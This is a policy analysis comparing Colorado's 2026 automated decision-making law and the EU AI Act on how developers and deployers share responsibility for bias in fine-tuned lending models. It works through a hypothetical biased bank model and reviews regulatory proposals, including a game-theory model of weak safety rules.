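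The new act drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. The remaining duties, which start on 1 January 2027, are mostly to provide information.

### What developers must tell deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about someone's loan, job, home, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. It defines "developer" more broadly than usual, to include firms that sell such a system, make a component for one, or turn a general tool into one.

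A developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, "to the extent known"
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having people review its results
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

The developer must also tell deployers about important updates. It can withhold trade secrets if it tells the deployer that it has withheld something.

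Several of these duties cover only what the developer already knows. The act doesn't require developers to find out whether their systems treat men and women differently. The attorney general's first draft of the detailed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), goes a little further in that a developer's instructions should explain how to monitor the system, including, "as appropriate", by analysing aggregate data. A bank following these instructions might compare approval rates by group, but the draft doesn't specify which analysis to use.

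### What an applicant learns

Suppose the bank operates in Colorado and its model turns down a woman who would have repaid. The bank must have told her beforehand that it uses automated technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must describe the model's role and explain how she can get more information, correct errors in her data and ask for a human review. The bank can combine this explanation with the notice that federal credit law already requires.

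The draft rules would also make the bank give its main reasons for the refusal. A reference to "internal standards" would be too vague, but the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. The bank could truthfully give her those reasons even if its officers, and the model trained on their decisions, had approved men with the same score and length of employment. She couldn't tell, because she would see only her own refusal.

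A human review may not help much either. The act requires one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the original evidence, must not simply defer to the model, and must have the authority to overturn the decision. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the draft rules also call for a reviewer who doesn't use automated decision technology for the review and who, where feasible, is independent of the original decision-maker. The bank's experienced loan officers could meet all these conditions, even though the model learned its bias from them. Even an unbiased reviewer would see only one file at a time.

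These duties still have some value, even though neither side has to measure downstream bias. A review can catch a wrong income figure, and the bank must keep records of its compliance for at least three years, which could help a later investigation.

### Dividing the damages

The act doesn't give applicants a new right to sue, but they can still sue under existing discrimination law. Under the act, courts divide responsibility in those cases between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault". If a court awarded an applicant $100,000 and found a vendor 30 per cent at fault and the bank 70 per cent, the vendor would owe $30,000. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the applicant might never receive the $30,000, because the act does not itself make each company liable for the whole sum.

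A court can't divide fault without knowing what each company did. It might have to compare the original model with the tuned one, check the officers' labels and examine how the bank chose its cut-off. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs have struggled to obtain even the applicants' scores. The act requires both companies to keep some records, but it doesn't require either to test which part of the system caused a disparity.

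A developer shares the liability only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. If a vendor sells software for sorting customer letters and a bank uses it to refuse loans, the vendor does not share the bank's liability.

The act also voids any contract clause that would let a company escape liability for its own discrimination. Without this rule, a large vendor might make every small lender promise to pay any damages awarded against the vendor, which would leave the vendor little financial reason to fix its product. The rule does not protect a deployer that uses a system for an unintended purpose if the developer met its documentation duties. Either side can still buy insurance.

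Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to document and notify. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a problem before facing enforcement, if the attorney general thinks correction is possible. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time job. That is very little for supervising every lender, employer and landlord in the state that uses these systems.

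### When the original developer is not a "developer"

Two exclusions matter most when companies build on each other's models. The first excludes an earlier developer if an unaffiliated company modifies the developer's system in a way that changes its intended use. The second excludes the maker of a component if someone integrates the component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". A third excludes a company that develops a system for internal use and doesn't offer it to anyone else.

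The table applies these to four versions of the bank example. No court has interpreted the act, so these are readings of its text.

| How the bank gets its loan model | Original developer | Vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tunes a general model itself** | Excluded, because the bank changed the intended use | None | Deployer only, because its use is internal |
| **Fine-tunes a model sold for lending** | "Developer" | None | Deployer only |
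| **Buys a vendor's product built on a general model** | Probably excluded | "Developer" | Deployer |
| **Buys a vendor's product containing a component made for lending** | "Developer" if it knows of the integration | "Developer" | Deployer |

In the first row, nobody has to write documentation. The bank turned a general model into a loan model, which would normally make it a "developer", but the internal-use exclusion applies. The original developer is also excluded. The bank must still notify applicants, but the act only requires it to pass on details about the model "to the extent" that a developer supplied them. The bank also remains liable for discrimination under existing law.

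The first exclusion depends on whether the model's use changes, which may have little to do with whether its bias changes. In the second row, the bank's officers might introduce all of the bias through their labels, but the original developer would keep its duties because the model is still for lending. The bank might instead only write a prompt telling a general chatbot to decide on loans. The prompting experiments suggest that stereotypes from the developer's training would carry over strongly. But the developer never offered the chatbot for lending, so it would have no documentation duty for that use and no share of the liability under the act. This holds even if a court decided that writing a prompt doesn't count as modifying the system.

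The Colorado Department of Law tries to deal with longer chains by defining a "midstream developer", a company that builds someone else's covered system into its own and sells the result. This company would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the upstream documentation and pass it on. The draft's example is an application built on other firms' language models, into which customers put their own data. But the rule covers only documentation that the act already requires. If the maker of the language model is excluded, the vendor may have nothing to pass on. (The August draft also cites the section on deployers' notices when it seems to mean the one on developers' documentation.)

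### Does the act reward not looking?

If a component maker loses its exclusion once it has actual knowledge, it seems to have a reason not to ask what its customers are building. The act's definition of important updates covers effects that a developer "knows or reasonably should know" are likely, but the component exclusion has no "should know" wording, so carelessness alone would not end it.

A developer that hosts fine-tuning for customers must find out which tuned models decide on loans before it can test them for bias with paired loan applications. But if it reads the training files to find out, it can less plausibly say that it didn't know about that use, which weakens its claim to the exclusion.

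But the exclusion is narrower than it looks. A component maker becomes a "developer" only if it designed, marketed, configured or contracted for the component to go into a decision system. A company that makes a truly general model doesn't take on the duties just by learning that one customer uses it for loans. The documentation section also applies when a developer "becomes aware" that its product is used for such decisions, but only if the use fits what the developer intended and agreed to. A company that sells a component for lending usually learns who its customers are when it signs contracts with them.

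Not knowing about a disparity also gives a company limited protection in court. An applicant who claims disparate impact does not have to prove that anyone knew about the disparity. A court dividing fault might count a vendor's failure to test against the vendor. American courts sometimes treat a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact as if it knew that fact, and they could do so here.

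The incentive is probably stronger for a developer's own bias tests. A vendor that tests its product and finds that it marks down older applicants has a "known" limitation, which it must disclose to every customer. A competitor that never ran the test has nothing to disclose and can still comply. The 2024 act's duty of care would have made skipping the test much riskier. Vendors do have other reasons to test, since customers ask for results and fixing a problem early costs less than a lawsuit. Nobody can measure which of these pressures is stronger, because the 2026 act isn't in force yet.

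Developers may gain even more from disclaimers. Almost every duty depends on the intended use, so a general-purpose developer can reduce its exposure by stating that its model is not for credit decisions, whether or not it checks that customers comply. The act explicitly excludes chatbots that give consumers information if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such uses.

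The attorney general's revised draft takes the opposite approach to deployers' knowledge. It would require deployers to name the sources of personal data about an applicant, and it presumes that they know which sources their vendors used. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a deployer with many vendors can't trace every source. That may well be true of a small lender, but the presumption means that deployers no longer gain by not asking their vendors. The presumption concerns data about the applicant, not the data that trained the model, and it puts the burden on the deployer.

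### Draft rules and a paused law

Colorado's attorney general published the first draft of the rules on 11 August 2026 and the revised draft on 6 October. The final rules are due before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

A main dispute is when a model "materially influences" a decision that a person also reviews. The first draft offered two tests, and Crenshaw reports that the second draft adopted the more lenient one, which is whether the model was a substantial factor in the outcome. The second draft presumes influence if the decision-maker saw the model's output and reached a result consistent with it, but the deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, an independent review of other substantial information. Crenshaw argues that the presumption penalises a reviewer who agrees with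 an accurate model for good reasons. But without the presumption, a bank might be able to avoid the act by having an officer click "confirm" on each refusal.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and other businesses asked for changes and more time at the hearing on 26 October. Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. As of 20 November, the start date was still 1 January, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

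For a time, though, the state may be unable to enforce the new duties. xAI's lawsuit challenged the 2024 act on six constitutional grounds, and the federal government joined on xAI's side. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, this was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The government argued that a duty to monitor outcomes and correct disparities pushes deployers to adjust their systems by race, which it called discriminatory in itself. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* also quotes the court's order of 27 April, which both sides had requested:

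- The attorney general may not start investigations or other enforcement under the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session.
- This covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.
- xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

If the attorney general adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI could wait until 28 January to file, and the court has no deadline for its ruling. The order also covers violations by companies other than xAI. A bank that failed to send notices in January would be breaking the law, but the attorney general, who alone can enforce that duty, could not act on it. Applicants could still sue for discrimination under the older laws.

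EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the replacement act omits many of the provisions xAI challenged, which could make some or all of the lawsuit moot. As of mid-November, the docket showed no ruling on whether it was moot, and the pause was still in effect.

### What the EU requires developers to pass on

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. It calls the company responsible for either one a "provider".

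Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documentation to companies ("downstream providers") that plan to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must help these companies understand what the model can and cannot do. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and number of parameters, as well as the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected and cleaned that data.

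The developer must also keep a more detailed file, which regulators can request. It includes what the model is designed to optimise for and, where applicable, the developer's methods for detecting bias in the training data. The Act doesn't require the developer to give either to downstream providers, so the bank would be entitled to know the model's size but not how the developer checked the training data for bias.

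A bank that uses open weights may get even less information. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters and architecture doesn't need either set of documents, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk". The developer must still publish a summary of the model's training content and have a copyright policy.

The European Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

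### One third of the original compute

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission set the threshold at fine-tuning that uses one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

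A common approximation for language models, which the guidelines also use, is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and another four to work out how to adjust itself. Suppose the bank starts with a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of Llama 3.1 8B, and fine-tunes it on 100,000 loan files of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all:

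- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
- The bank's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

The bank's training compute is about 500,000 times below the line. Both compute estimates use the same number of parameters, so the line amounts to a third of the original training tokens, or 5 trillion. To reach it, the bank would need 50 billion loan files of 100 tokens each, about six for every person on Earth. LoRA would use even less compute because it skips some of the training calculations.

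If the bank doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which is still roughly 70,000 times what the bank used.

### Why compute is a poor measure of bias

Compute measures how much arithmetic the training took, and depends very little on what the model learns from the examples. If the bank corrected its officers' worst mistakes by changing "deny" to "approve" in the files of creditworthy women, the tuned model could treat women quite differently, but the training would use practically the same compute.

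In Wang and Russakovsky's image experiments, changing the mix of fine-tuning images greatly reduced the gap between men and women without changing the amount of training. Conversely, a lot of compute can change bias very little, as in the later pre-training of the small OLMo 2 model, which had acquired most of its preference for stereotyped sentences early on.

A deployer can also change who gets a loan by rewriting the prompt or raising the cut-off score. Neither change involves training, so no threshold for training compute would cover them.

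The Commission designed the compute threshold to identify modifications that significantly change how general, capable or dangerous a model is, not how biased it is. The threshold determines who must keep the model's documentation, copyright policy and training summary. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach it at first, and a company whose modification does reach it has to document only its own changes. Without some threshold, every small firm that fine-tunes a model might have to produce paperwork for a product it didn't build and knows little about. Compute is at least fairly easy to estimate before training begins, whereas a change in bias shows up only in tests on a particular task.

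The line seems reasonable for that purpose. A bank below it still has duties, because the Act regulates the bank's lending system separately.

### The bank as provider of a lending system

The EU AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. A company that develops such a system and puts it into use under its own name is the system's provider, even if it is also the only user. The bank that fine-tunes a general model for its own lending would therefore be both provider and deployer. Under Colorado's internal-use exclusion, the same bank has no developer's duties.

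If the bank buys a finished lending system, the vendor is the provider. The bank can become the provider by putting its own name on the system, substantially modifying it, or turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A modification is generally substantial if the vendor's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. This exception gives European developers a similar reason to write disclaimers.

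A provider of a high-risk system must check its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take suitable steps to prevent and reduce them. It must also examine its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. This duty is central to the bank's problem, because the bank has used the officers' decisions as a measure of creditworthiness. The Act also highlights feedback loops, where a system's results affect its future data, as a lender's refusals do.

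These duties fall on the organisation that chose the labels, holds them and can change them. The Act doesn't explain in any detail how the bank should check the developer's original training data, which the bank has never seen, so it would have to rely on the developer's documentation and its own tests. The Act also doesn't set a maximum gap in approval or error rates, so two banks could check the same data honestly and disagree about whether the result was acceptable.

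Privacy law gives data on ethnic origin special protection, which could hinder these checks. The AI Act therefore allows a provider to use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. The provider must protect the data, delete them afterwards and not give other parties access. So the bank could measure the disparity and send the model's developer a summary of the error rates when asking for help, but it couldn't send the underlying records. Sex is not in the specially protected category, so checking for gender bias is legally simpler.

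As a deployer, the bank must also monitor the system, have competent people oversee it and make sure the input data the bank controls are relevant and representative. Before first using the system, the bank must assess which groups it could harm and how. If the provider is a separate vendor, the bank must report serious problems to the vendor, which must collect information on how the system performs in use. This gives vendors a legal reason to ask for results they would otherwise seldom see, although the Act leaves much of the detail to them.

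Most of these rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to delay them, partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to lending, hiring and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. A private company's system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore launch its loan model in November 2027 and avoid the bias checks as long as it did not significantly change the design.

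In the meantime, other European laws apply to the bank. Discrimination law forbids lenders to treat people worse because of their sex or ethnic origin, and can also cover apparently neutral rules that put one group at a disadvantage. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights against important decisions made entirely by machine. In December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself a decision of this kind if the lender relies heavily on it. A vendor that scores loan applicants can therefore be responsible under the regulation even if the bank sends the refusal.

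## Proposals for dividing the work: disclosure, direct duties and incentives

Neither the Colorado act nor the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general model to find out how its choices affect a bank's loan applicants, and neither sets a maximum gap between groups. Researchers have suggested ways to go further. Raman and colleagues want developers and deployers to gather and share more information. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers putting legal duties directly on the firms that modify models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to model how a rule for one firm changes what the other does.

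### Gathering information instead of fixing outcomes

Raman and colleagues decline to recommend a numerical fairness threshold for general-purpose models, such as a law could set by requiring lenders to approve women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. What counts as fair depends on the use, and the developer doesn't know all the uses in advance. They also think researchers don't yet understand well enough how a developer's choices affect fairness in a customer's product. The unlearning experiments support this view, since large cuts in a model's stereotypes often changed its decisions only slightly.

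Removing bias can also make a model less useful. For example, a language model could help find clauses in property deeds that once barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. But if the developer has trained the model to avoid racist language, it may be unable to identify these clauses.

This example is an illustration, not a test result, and a more careful method might stop a model from writing racist text while leaving it able to recognise such text. The example is also a better argument against removing offensive language from a model than against correcting its decisions, since a model that judged creditworthy men and women equally well could presumably still read old deeds. Raman and colleagues do want developers to fix clear problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive.

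For less obvious problems, they want developers to study which biases survive fine-tuning, how the amount and type of fine-tuning data affect them, and whether safeguards withstand deliberate attack. A developer that can't afford this research would have to disclose enough information for outsiders to do it.

Developers would also disclose which companies they supply. Investigators could then trace a discriminatory product to the model behind it and see when many organisations depend on the same model. If a lender, a landlord and an employer all use a model that misjudges people with career breaks, the same person could be refused a loan, a flat and a job, and none of the three would notice a pattern.

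Deployers would disclose:

- what they use the model for, and whether they have modified it
- which social groups their users belong to
- what the system remembers about users and how it personalises its answers.

The bank would have to report on applicants rather than users for the figures on its loan model to be of much help, because loan officers use the model but applicants bear the consequences. Personalisation matters more for the model that answers customers' letters, because that model might treat people differently based on their names.

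Deployers would also test their systems before and after release, on real and artificial data, and let outsiders do some of the testing. The bank could run its model on old applications before release and track actual decisions afterwards. Raman and colleagues warn against relying on complaints, because people often don't recognise this kind of harm.

### Trade secrets and sensitive labels

Companies often treat their customer lists as commercial secrets, as Workday did. Raman and colleagues would let companies give sensitive details only to regulators, certification bodies or approved researchers. They also acknowledge that even US federal agencies have struggled to list their uses of AI, which they have had to do since 2020.

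They don't ask developers to disclose pre-training data or fine-tuning methods, partly because companies treat these as proprietary and partly because outsiders don't yet know how to interpret them. That limits the burden on developers, but the bank still lacks some of the information it most needs. Even a rough description of the training data could help it decide what to test.

The bank needs group labels to compare error rates, but a file that identifies noncitizens or gay people could expose them to surveillance if it leaked or a government demanded it. Raman and colleagues recommend collecting as few characteristics as possible and storing them separately from other records. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and some applicants will reasonably refuse to answer.

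Under some proposals, a firm's duties would depend on the possible harm and the firm's resources, to protect small firms. Regulators would consider how serious the decisions are, whether people can avoid the system, how many people it affects and which groups bear the harm. A small lender would therefore have fewer duties than a national bank, but it would still have some because lending decisions are serious.

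The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has to act on the information. The bank could report a wide gap in approval rates and change nothing. Raman and colleagues concede that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, but point out that published audits have sometimes led companies to change their products. The pressure to change is probably weaker in lending, because someone who urgently needs a loan is unlikely to choose a bank by its fairness statistics.

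### Duties for firms that modify models

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, focus mainly on other harms, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fake pornographic images. But they start from a similar problem, which is that customers can undo a developer's precautions. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's model by fine-tuning it or building software around it, which would include the bank.

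Ideally, regulators would regulate such a firm only if its changes had probably raised a risk to an unacceptable level and duties on the firm would meaningfully reduce that risk. They can't easily observe either condition, so the paper lists simpler criteria as substitutes. A good criterion should track the risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not catch too many firms. The table applies Williams and colleagues' examples to the bank that fine-tunes a model on 100,000 loan files.

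| What the criterion looks at | Example | Would it cover the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm** | It has more than a set number of employees | Yes for a large bank, no for a small lender |
| **The modification** | It used more than a set amount of compute | Almost certainly not |
| **The modified model** | The developer's evidence that the model is safe no longer applies | Only if that evidence dealt with lending |
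| **The original model** | Its training used more than a set amount of compute | Probably, if the bank chose a leading model |
| **The original developer** | It allows fine-tuning on more than a set number of examples | Depends on the number |

None of these criteria concerns the bank's labels, which cause its problem. A small lender with equally biased officers would treat each applicant just as unfairly, but a rule based on staff numbers would exempt it.

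Firms covered by the rules might have to register with an authority, update the developer's documentation, test the modified model, add safeguards or report incidents. The advantage is that a regulator could act directly against the firm that caused the problem, instead of waiting for the developer to act.

Imposing duties directly on firms that modify models is difficult because there are so many of them. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. Rules tend to cost small firms proportionately more, so some would leave the market, and others might ignore the rules, expecting nobody to check. Many also know too little about the original model to judge what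 their changes did to it. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, though this may be because it is so hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

### Other ways to control modifications

Governments could instead make the original developers responsible for limiting the risks of modification. Developers might have to screen customers, monitor fine-tuning, forbid some changes, or account for likely changes when they assess a model's risks. Regulators would have far fewer firms to supervise, but most of these controls don't work for models with open weights. The controls could also lead developers to spy on their customers or forbid useful modifications. A developer might avoid rules on its own training by fine-tuning the model through a subsidiary.

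Another option is to clarify tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone's carelessness. This keeps the rules narrow, because nobody pays until harm occurs. But claimants must prove what went wrong, usually with much less information than the companies have. Voluntary guidance costs little and lets governments try out rules before making them compulsory, though firms can ignore it.

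Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now. When governments regulate the original developers, they should also require them to plan for modifications. Direct duties on downstream firms would come later, if harms from modified models continued. The paper suggests three questions for deciding who should have these duties:

1. Do the regulations already cover the original model?
2. Has the firm knowingly or intentionally made a significant change to its safeguards?
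3. Does the firm have any other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk?

If the answer to the first question and at least one of the others is yes, the firm would have to register and show either that the risk is acceptable or that it has brought the risk under control.

The bank hasn't deliberately altered any safeguards, and its managers trust the loan officers, so it could honestly answer no to the last two questions. Most biased fine-tuning is probably unintended and unsuspected in the same way, and so is much of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to safety training. A test that depends on what a firm knows or suspects will miss many of these cases, and it gives the firm a reason not to look closely.

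Better information could partly fix this. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer's warning could count as a reason to suspect unacceptable risk. If the developer told all its customers that a model trained on past loan decisions can copy the biases in those decisions, the bank could no longer easily claim ignorance. The research that Raman and colleagues want from developers would provide the evidence for such warnings.

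### A game between developer and specialist

Both proposals add duties without working out how the other firm might respond. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari first modelled how such firms share work in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023). In their model, a developer builds a general product, a specialist adapts it to one field, and the two agree in advance how to split the revenue. Depending on its costs and revenue, the specialist may improve the product further, sell it as it is, or stay out of the market.

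Their 2025 paper adds safety and regulation. It uses a single number for safety, which stands for the absence of many kinds of harm, including bias. In the simplest version, safety is all that matters:

- β₀ is the level of safety that the developer reaches.
- β₁ is the final level, after the specialist's work.
- r is the revenue for each unit of final safety.
- δ is the developer's share of that revenue.
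- c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for the developer and the specialist.

Their profits are

developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The developer invests first and anticipates what the specialist will do.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1, and the firms split the revenue equally, so δ is ½. If the specialist raises safety by x, it earns an extra ½x and pays x². Its profit is highest when the marginal cost of safety, 2x, equals the marginal revenue, ½, so it adds ¼. The specialist adds this much whatever the developer does, so the developer faces the same calculation and also adds ¼. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm's profit is ½ × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

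Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.50, and requires nothing of the developer. Final safety then falls to 0.49, because the developer earns more by not investing. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist still has to reach 0.49 to sell anything. Doing so costs 0.49² = 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the specialist stays in business with a profit of about 0.005. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, compared with the 0.1875 it earned before.

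Lower requirements can reduce safety more. If the developer does nothing, it earns half of whatever level the regulator sets, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing when that level is above 0.375. A requirement just above 0.375 would therefore cut safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep investing and the rule has no effect.

The table compares several rules, using the same costs and the same equal split.

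| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

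A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. The pair of rules in the last row reaches the same level of safety and makes both firms better off than without regulation.

The firms don't choose this outcome themselves because, once the developer has reached 0.50, the specialist earns more by stopping at 0.75 (0.313 instead of 0.250). The developer expects this, so without a rule it won't invest 0.50 in the first place. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it lets each firm invest knowing that the other must invest too.

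### How general is the result?

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always a weak rule for the specialist that lowers safety, unless one firm takes all the revenue. The range of harmful rules is narrower when the developer's share is small. If the developer gets 20 per cent of the revenue in the example above, only requirements between 0.45 and 0.50 lower safety.

In a June 2025 revision by Laufer and colleagues, firms can invest in performance as well as safety, and the same effect appears in a wide range of cases. Rules for both firms could lower safety if they were too weak, but a rule for the developer alone never did.

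The developer doesn't always stop investing. In the original paper's example, the firms can agree on a new revenue split after the regulator announces the requirement of 0.49. The developer then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and still invests 0.245, almost as much as before. Final safety again falls to 0.49, but the rule mainly shifts money from the specialist to the developer.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to food safety. If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, the suppliers may relax their checks. He also points out that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

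### What the firms have to know

The theory assumes that the firms know a lot about each other. Laufer and colleagues treat both firms' costs as public knowledge in the 2023 model, and the 2025 solution also depends on knowing them. The developer must be able to predict how the specialist will respond, and the specialist must see how much safety work the developer has done before deciding how much to add. The low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that real developers and deployers rarely know this much.

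The regulator must also be able to measure safety and impose penalties large enough that no firm would risk them. The theory fits the first proposal least well on this point, because a minimum safety level requires the kind of fixed number that Raman and colleagues decline to set.

This also requires that safer products earn more money. That may be true of a medical tool that hospitals compare with others before buying. It is less obvious for lending, because the bank buys the model but the applicants suffer from its bias. If fairness brought in no revenue, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so the developer would have no effort to withdraw.

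In the equations, the specialist can only add to the safety it receives, although fine-tuning often reduces it, as the June version acknowledges in a footnote. It can also make up for anything the developer leaves undone, if it spends enough. In the experiments, however, each side's work sometimes depended on the other's. Where the specialist can't replace the developer's work, a developer that cut back could do more harm than the theory predicts, though it would also risk losing the specialist as a customer.

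### What would have changed for the bank

The disclosure proposal gives the bank the best chance of finding out that its model has copied the loan officers' bias. Before it started, the bank could have learned from published research on fine-tuning that its labels might be biased. Tests before release would have shown that the model approved fewer women, though not whether the difference was justified. Tests after release could have added some evidence of bias if the women the model approved repaid more often than the men. But the bank could still have kept the model after seeing these results.

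Direct duties could have forced it to act, but the three-question test would probably have left it out. Williams and colleagues' advice to the original developers would have been more useful. They suggest that developers recommend tests for modified models and tell customers when a change seems to have increased a risk. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning could test the model with paired loan applications and send the bank the results. A developer that releases open weights could only publish the test, and the bank might not use it.

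The game theory is most useful for deciding whom to regulate. For this bank, the developer could stop working on bias with little effect, because most of the problem comes from the officers' labels. The equations can represent this by making safety very expensive for the developer. If c₀ is 10 instead of 1, the developer invests only 0.025 to begin with, and the worst weak rule lowers final safety by about 5 per cent instead of 25. If the bank only wrote a prompt, the developer's work would matter much more, and a weak rule that applied only to the bank would be riskier.

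A strict rule could make the bank correct its labels, but a regulator would have trouble checking compliance. Suppose the rule required the true positive rate for women to be at least 95 per cent of the rate for men. The bank's ratio is 75 per cent, so it would have to change its training data or its cut-off scores. But the regulator could not measure these rates directly, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. If it used the officers' decisions as the standard instead, the bank would pass without changing anything.
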